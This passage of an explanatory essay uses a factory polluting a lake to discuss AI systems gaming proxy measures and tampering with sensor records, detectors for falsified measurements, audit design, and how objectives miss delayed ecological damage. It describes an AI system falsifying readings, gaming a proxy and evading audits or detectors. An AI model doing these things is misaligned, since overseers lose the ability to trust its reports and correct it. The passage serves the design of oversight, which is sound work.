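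The most useful idea was to learn from failed tampering. The researchers trained a language model to predict the measurements, then trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to recognise examples in which the measurements disagreed. If the buoy shows plenty of oxygen while a camera shows dead trout, something may have interfered with the buoy. A probe that recognises such weeks may also recognise weeks when interference falsified every instrument's readings.

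Each detector's score was how often it ranked a genuine good outcome above a false one, so guessing scores 50%. On the diamond programs, four techniques beat the simple methods. On the stories, the probe for failed tampering did best but was far from perfect. It also did notably better than the simple methods on the text conditions. On the code, no technique came close to a detector trained with the correct answers, partly because the models could not predict the test results well.

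These results show that detection is possible in some cases, but the test conditions were very different from those of a real lake. The researchers built the false outcomes into fixed sets of examples, so no system was trying to avoid the detector. The models were small, with at most seven billion parameters. The best method also relies on evidence from failed attempts, which two of the four sets lacked. If a system altered every reading successfully on its first attempt, the method would have no such evidence to learn from.

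*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tested many ways to flag cases where a model's internal activity differs from its activity in training. Some detectors separated normal from abnormal cases very well on particular tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks. The paper concludes that such methods may suit low-stakes applications, but that high-stakes use probably needs better detectors and better tests of them.

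Even a mediocre detector can help people decide where to look. Suppose the system falsified its records for 10 weeks out of 1,000, and a detector flags 90% of those weeks but also 10% of the honest ones. Only 9 of its 108 alarms are real, so an alarm alone doesn't justify punishing anyone. But if inspectors recheck stored water samples from those 108 weeks, they can find 9 false records, whereas checking 108 weeks at random would find about one.

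### Which defences address which problem

An air pump beside the buoy and an edited database produce the same false impression of the lake, but they call for different precautions.

| Defence | Against the air pump (gaming) | Against the edited record (tampering) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent sensors | Works if they measure other places or properties | Works if the system cannot reach their data |
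| Random field audits | Work if auditors measure more than the proxy | Work if auditors take their own readings |
| Measures withheld from training | Work if the pump does not improve them too | Work if the system cannot alter them |
| A separate party computes the score | Does not work | Protects the computation, but not the sensor |

**Independent sensors** need separate owners as well as separate instruments. If three organisations each keep their own buoy and database, and the score uses the middle reading, the system gains nothing unless it falsifies two of them. But if all three measure oxygen at the same outfall, the air pump would work as well as before. Adding a clarity meter or a fish survey deals with that trick, but each new measure takes money and staff. In the University of Bonn's interview, the researchers call the usual result a "proxy treadmill", in which people keep adding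 measures as they discover what the old ones missed.

Random field audits can reveal both gaming and falsified readings, because an auditor who samples the lake with a net does not rely on the factory's record. But the auditor has to measure something besides the proxy. An auditor who tested only the oxygen beside the buoy while the air pump was running would get the same good result as the buoy.

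Editing the record earns 30 points a week more than treating the waste. If auditors visit in 5% of weeks, chosen at random, the penalty for a false record must exceed 30/0.05, or 600 points, for editing to earn less on average than treating the waste. A system that edits the record every week has a 26% chance of going half a year without a visit and a 7% chance of going a full year. The system must also be unable to change how the penalty is applied to its reward, since it could otherwise edit the penalty too.

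Developers should be careful about training a system on audit results, because this discourages the tampering that auditors find but rewards any tampering they miss. They can avoid rewarding better concealment by stopping the system when it fails an audit and then finding out why it failed.

**Measures withheld from training** worked in the Volkswagen case because the company had designed its software around the laboratory test, and its sales did not yet depend on road measurements. Russia's emissions inventory was useful for a similar reason, because the factories' credits did not depend on it. Both measures could become less useful once companies know that regulators will use them. Hidden measures also need to be inaccessible to the AI system, since a capable system might find them in the town's files.

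**Having a separate party compute the score** stops the factory from changing the formula or the final number, but not from manipulating the sample. The party also has to care whether the answer is right. An outside auditor for the Russian projects confirmed figures that were physically impossible. Germany had a stronger reason to check because it would have had to make up for a false credit with a real reduction.

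For the factory, the town should first remove the system's ability to write to the sensors and their records, so that no penalty is needed to deter tampering. It can then choose sampling dates at random, have its own staff collect the water, and send the samples to a laboratory that the factory does not pay. These steps do not prevent gaming, so the town also needs to survey the trout, the insects and the mussels on the lake bed regularly. An annual survey may not detect the death of the mussels until eleven months later.

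## Whether the warning comes in time

Even if nobody falsifies a lake survey, it can still reveal pollution a year late. Often the delay does little harm, because the lake clears once the factory stops polluting it. But some lakes have a threshold beyond which they stay polluted whatever the factory does, and the last reading before that threshold may look much like the previous year's.

### A lake with a point of no return

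Carpenter, Ludwig and Brock (1999), in *Management of eutrophication for lakes subject to potentially irreversible change*, modelled lakes that turn green when they receive too much phosphorus. In a common simplified version of their model, next year's pollution is

X_next = X + a − bX + X²/(1 + X²)

X is the phosphorus in the water, and a is the load, the amount people add each year. A share b of X leaves each year as water flows out and phosphorus settles. The last term is the phosphorus the mud releases back into the water. It is close to zero in a clean lake but climbs steeply as the lake gets dirtier, because rotting algae use up the oxygen near the bottom, and mud without oxygen releases more phosphorus. The quantities are scaled, so they have no units.

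When b = 0.42 and there is no load, a lake with X below about 0.54 clears because more phosphorus leaves each year than the mud releases. Above that level, the mud releases more than leaves, and pollution rises until it settles near 1.84. With the same b, the lake has a clean steady state only if the load is at most about 0.046. At a load of 0.04, a clean lake settles at X = 0.14.

Now suppose the factory adds 0.06 a year to a clean lake.

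| Year | Pollution, X | If the load stops in that year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.168 | The lake recovers |
| 10 | 0.243 | The lake recovers |
| 15 | 0.317 | The lake recovers |
| 20 | 0.435 | The lake recovers |
| 22 | 0.515 | The lake recovers |
| 23 | 0.568 | The lake is lost |
| 28 | 1.062 | The lake is lost |

Around year 10, pollution rises by only 0.014 a year, so the lake seems to be settling down. If the factory closes in year 22, pollution takes another 16 years to fall below 0.1, but if it closes in year 23, pollution keeps climbing and passes 1 in year 38, after 15 years without any discharge. In the year when closing the factory becomes too late, pollution rises by 0.053, not much more than the 0.044 of the year before.

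Not every lake behaves like this. Carpenter and colleagues divide polluted lakes into three classes by how they respond to a lower load. Reversible lakes recover at once and in proportion to the cut, hysteretic lakes recover only if the cut is extreme and lasts for some time, and irreversible lakes do not recover through lower loads alone. In the simplified model, where b is the rate at which the lake flushes itself, a lake is reversible if b is above about 0.65, hysteretic if b is between 0.5 and about 0.65, and irreversible if b is below 0.5. A designer therefore needs to know how quickly the lake flushes itself before deciding how much a late warning matters.

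Real lakes can take a long time to respond. At Shagawa Lake in Minnesota, a new treatment plant cut phosphorus from outside sources by 80% in 1973. According to a case summary by Jacqui Meyers of CSIRO, the Australian research agency, the lake was still short of oxygen in 1981 because of phosphorus from its sediment. Farm soil can hold even more phosphorus. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Study shows eutrophic lakes may not recover for a millennium* reports Stephen Carpenter's warning that pollution fed by phosphorus-rich soil can't be reversed unless people substantially change how they manage the soil.

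### What a penalty, a cap and a gate do

Suppose the factory's controller chooses each year between a load of 0.06 and none. It receives a reward of B per unit of load, because more product means more waste, and its objective subtracts λX. If it looks one year ahead, running the factory adds 0.06B to its reward and 0.06λ to its penalty, in both year 1 and year 22. If B is greater than λ, the controller runs the factory every year and takes the lake past the point of no return, because the penalty for the discharge that crosses that point is no larger than for any other.

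The right cap on X depends on how fast people can respond. With a cap of 0.5, the reading first exceeds the limit in year 22, and the lake survives if the factory stops at once. If the laboratory needs a year to process the samples, the lake is lost. With a cap of 0.25, the first warning comes in year 11, which leaves eleven years to act. The lower cap also allows more production in the long run. Holding the lake at 0.5 would require limiting the load to 0.01 a year, whereas at 0.23 the lake can take 0.046 a year because the mud releases much less.

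The gate in *The Biological Veto & Planetary Boundaries* closes as the substrate nears its critical level, and in that simulation growth stops in time. In the shallow-lake model the same design can fail. Suppose a gate throttles the discharge itself, so that the load is

0.06 / (1 + e^(50(X − 0.54)))

In year 22 the gate still lets through about 80% of the full load, and a year later pollution in the lake reaches 0.553, too high for the lake to recover. Pollution keeps rising, so the gate closes and never reopens, and the town loses both the lake and the product. If the designer centres the gate on 0.25 instead of 0.54, pollution settles at about 0.23 and the factory keeps running at roughly three quarters of the full load.

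A cap on the load avoids the delay. At 0.04 a year the lake settles at 0.14, and the limit can be enforced with a meter in the pipe, without any reading from the lake. But whoever sets the cap has to know that 0.04 is safe. If b is really 0.38 instead of 0.42, the largest safe load falls to about 0.038, and a factory that keeps to the 0.04 cap will eventually ruin the lake.

A designer may be unable to settle that uncertainty. Singh, Reed and Keller (2015), in *Many-objective robust decision making for managing an ecosystem*, call uncertainty deep when decision makers don't know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities of a model's key parameters, its structure or the right objective. An expected-value calculation is then a poor guide to the cap, because it needs those probabilities.

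### Signs that a lake is losing its resilience

The level of pollution gives little warning that the threshold is near. Gsell (2016) notes that an ecosystem's state often changes little before a sudden and lasting shift. Ecologists have therefore looked for warning signs in how the readings fluctuate.

A lake near a threshold recovers more slowly from small disturbances, which ecologists call critical slowing down. Suppose a storm washes extra phosphorus into the model lake while it is at its clean steady state. The table shows how long the extra phosphorus lasts at different loads. It also shows the variance that small random disturbances of constant size would produce.

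| Load | Steady level of X | Extra phosphorus left after a year | Years until half is gone | Variance compared with no load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 58% | 1.3 | 1 |
| 0.04 | 0.14 | 85% | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| 0.046 | 0.21 | 97% | 21 | 10 |

The load rises by 15% between the last two rows, but the variance quadruples. Autocorrelation, which measures how closely each reading resembles the one before it, also rises. Someone who sees both rising can suspect a threshold without knowing where it is.

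In *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011) set out to cause a regime shift in a whole lake. Small fish that eat plankton dominated the lake, which had only 39 adult largemouth bass. The researchers added 12 bass in 2008 and 30 in 2009, and the bass then produced about 1,300 young. The bass drove the small fish into hiding and eventually reduced them to low numbers, which changed the plankton too. A neighbouring lake, already full of bass, served as a comparison.

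Floating sensors measured chlorophyll, a sign of algae, every five minutes, and each day the researchers calculated statistics from the previous 28 days of readings. In the altered lake, variance was high for most of 2009 and early 2010, and the rate of recovery was close to zero for several weeks in each year. The neighbouring lake showed no such pattern. These signals appeared more than a year before the food web finished changing in late summer 2010.

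The result is good evidence that the signals exist in nature, but the conditions were unusually favourable. Carpenter and colleagues changed the lake slowly, sampled it often, and knew that a shift was coming. They point out that outside shocks can cause false alarms, and that warnings may fail when measurement errors are large or something pushes the lake over its threshold too fast. They did not test whether anyone could have reversed the shift. The factory with a load of 0.06 pushes its lake over the threshold too fast. With one reading a year, a window of 28 readings would not be full until five years after the lake was lost.

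A later experiment tested whether people can act on a warning. Researchers gradually added phosphorus and nitrogen to a small lake in Michigan and stopped when the statistics met criteria they had fixed in advance. The University of Virginia (2017) reported that the warnings came more than two weeks before an algal bloom, and that the bloom reversed after the researchers cut off the nutrients. In PBS Wisconsin's *Study shows possible way to head off algal blooms*, Carpenter puts the lead time at two to about six weeks, compared with a few days for earlier forecasts.

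That is enough time for a factory that can close a valve, but much too little for one that first has to build a treatment plant. Contamin and Ellison (2009) tested whether six indicators leave enough time to prevent a shift in a model lake. One based on rapid fluctuations gave the best warning. They identify inertia, the speed at which the lake responds to a change in management, as a key factor in whether prevention works. Michael Pace, who led the Michigan study, said it would be better to reduce nutrients from the start than to rely on warnings.

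The signals have done much worse on ordinary monitoring data. In *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) examined long-term plankton records from nine lakes, including Windermere in England and Lake Mendota in Wisconsin. They found several abrupt changes, but only four met their criteria for a critical transition, the kind of change that slowing down should precede. Plant and animal plankton in the same lake could change in different ways.

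Most indicators predicted no better than chance. The best group of methods combined several species and classified 71% of the yearly series correctly, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 87%. These figures overstate the methods' accuracy, because O'Brien and colleagues chose the data processing that worked best on the lakes with transitions. They also caution that their classification of past shifts is a best guess, since observations alone cannot establish the mechanism.

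One version of a machine-learning model caught 92% of the transitions in monthly data, but correctly cleared only 20% of the series without one. If ten of 100 lakes were heading for a transition, it would catch nine and raise false alarms at 72. A version trained on rescaled data had the opposite problem and missed most transitions. O'Brien and colleagues see some merit in the first version when missing a transition is worse than intervening unnecessarily.

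These results are more discouraging because lakes should be the easy case. A 2026 review, *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, finds that theory gives a stronger reason to expect slowing down in shallow lakes than in the other ecosystems it covers. It also describes lake sediments that record years of flickering between clear and murky water before a permanent change. But a record of one lake that collapsed doesn't show how often other lakes flickered and recovered.

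Choosing what to measure is also difficult. *Time scale of resilience loss* explains that a variable unrelated to the coming shift should show no slowing, and gives salinity before an algal bloom as an example. The town's oxygen buoy might warn of a bloom but not of a collapse in the mussel population. An AI system that keeps a reading steady can also unintentionally remove the warning signal. If the controller reduces its discharge whenever pollution rises and increases it whenever pollution falls, the variance stays low while the lake loses its ability to recover. People would then have to watch how much the controller adjusts the discharge to keep the reading steady.

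### Extinction debt

Species can also be doomed long before they disappear. The ecologist David Tilman and his colleagues popularised the term extinction debt in 1994 for extinctions that past loss of habitat has made inevitable but that have not yet happened. The usual rough estimate comes from the relationship between species and area:

S = cA^z

Ecologists estimate how many species a habitat can support with the equation S = cA^z, where S is the number of species, A is the area, and c and z are constants fitted to data. With z = 0.25, halving a habitat that holds 100 species leaves room for about 84. If all 100 are still there the following year, the extinction debt, meaning the losses still to come, is about 16 species. Because the count has not changed, an objective tied to species richness would assign no penalty to the clearance.

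Freshwater mussels are especially prone to this. Some species live for many decades, and their larvae must attach to fish before they can grow. Suppose the mussels in the factory's lake live for 60 years, with equal numbers of every age, and the factory's silt kills all the young from now on. After ten years, a count of all the mussels would still be five sixths of the original, but a count of young mussels would have fallen to zero in the first year.

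Unlike a crossed threshold, a debt can still be reversed while enough adults are alive, by removing the silt so that the mussels can breed again. The delay hides the damage, but it also gives people time to repair it, provided that they measure reproduction and not just how many mussels there are.

### How AI methods treat delay

An objective can count late damage only if the system looks far enough ahead. Suppose the controller in year 22, with the same penalty on X, compares closing for good with running for one more year and then closing. If it looks only one year ahead, the extra year adds 0.06λ to the penalty. If it counts all later years, the extra year adds about 4.8λ with a discount factor of 0.9 a year and about 158λ with a factor of 0.99. The extra year's output is worth 0.06B, so the controller runs the extra year and loses the lake when B exceeds λ with the one-year horizon, about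 80λ with the 0.9 factor, and about 2,600λ with the 0.99 factor.

Even a simple penalty can therefore work if the controller discounts the future very little. But a weekly discount factor of 0.99 gives almost no weight to the death of the last mussel in 60 years' time. To give that death half the weight it would have today, the designer would need a weekly factor of about 0.9998.

To catch delayed effects, impact penalties with a stepwise baseline usually simulate what follows if the system does nothing after its latest action. In the shallow-lake model, every discharge up to year 21 looks temporary in this simulation, because the lake recovers once the factory stops. Only the last discharge, in year 22, leads to a lost lake, and a short simulation misses most of the damage. Ten years after that decision, the simulated lake is at 0.70 with the discharge and 0.33 without it. This gap of 0.37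 is about a fifth of the eventual gap.

Lindner and colleagues suggest simulating the system's current policy instead. If that policy is to discharge 0.06 every year, a 30-year simulation shows the loss of the lake from the start, when a lower load would still prevent it. But the penalty for this year's discharge then includes damage that depends mainly on later discharges, so skipping a single year barely reduces it. The designer has to use such a penalty to choose between whole policies rather than between one year's actions.

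All of this depends on the system's own model of the lake. Suppose the controller fits a straight line to its readings up to year 10, predicting each year's pollution from the year before. The line fits well and forecasts that pollution will level off at about 0.27. A controller that relies on this forecast has no reason to stop, however patient it is. *Understanding, Predicting, and Managing Regime Shifts in Lakes* (2017) warns that statistical models fitted to past data tend to underestimate the chance of regime shifts, and that managers should not use them to conclude that irreversible change is unlikely. More data from the clean lake would not help much, because the mud's release hardly affects the readings until pollution is high. An experiment that polluted the lake enough to find the threshold could destroy the lake.

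### Load, condition or safety margin

If a lake may not recover from phosphorus pollution, it is better to limit how much phosphorus enters it than to rely on a measure of the lake's condition, because that measure may give no usable warning until it is too late. A measure of condition is better if the lake responds quickly and the damage is reversible, or if nobody knows which discharges matter.

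The town also needs readings of the lake to find out whether its load limit is still right. A run of dry years could reduce the flow of water out of the lake, which lowers b and therefore the safe load. *Direct policy search for robust multi-objective management* (Quinn, Reed and Keller, 2017) studies a town that wants the economic benefits of polluting but also a low probability of crossing the threshold. Its method searches for a rule that uses the lake's current phosphorus level to set how much the town discharges, instead of following a schedule fixed in advance. Such a rule can correct for surprises as long as the readings arrive while the lake can still recover.

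A safety margin covers the uncertainty that neither measure can resolve, and its size depends on the delay in stopping the load as much as on the measurement error. Suppose the factory needs three years to shut down after a decision, and readings may be too low by 0.05. The last year in which the load can stop is year 22, so somebody has to decide in year 19, when pollution is 0.404 and the reading could be as low as 0.354. The trigger should therefore be a reading of about 0.35, although the lake could recover by itself from anything below 0.54. This trigger assumes that the value of b is right. If the designer is unsure of b, the trigger should be lower still, and the lake can sustain more production at 0.23 anyway.

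Early-warning signals can add to this margin but shouldn't replace it. A rise in variance is a good reason to cut the load, since the factory loses only some output if the alarm is false. The absence of a warning doesn't justify raising the load, because, judging by the nine lakes, a lake may be close to its threshold without showing one.
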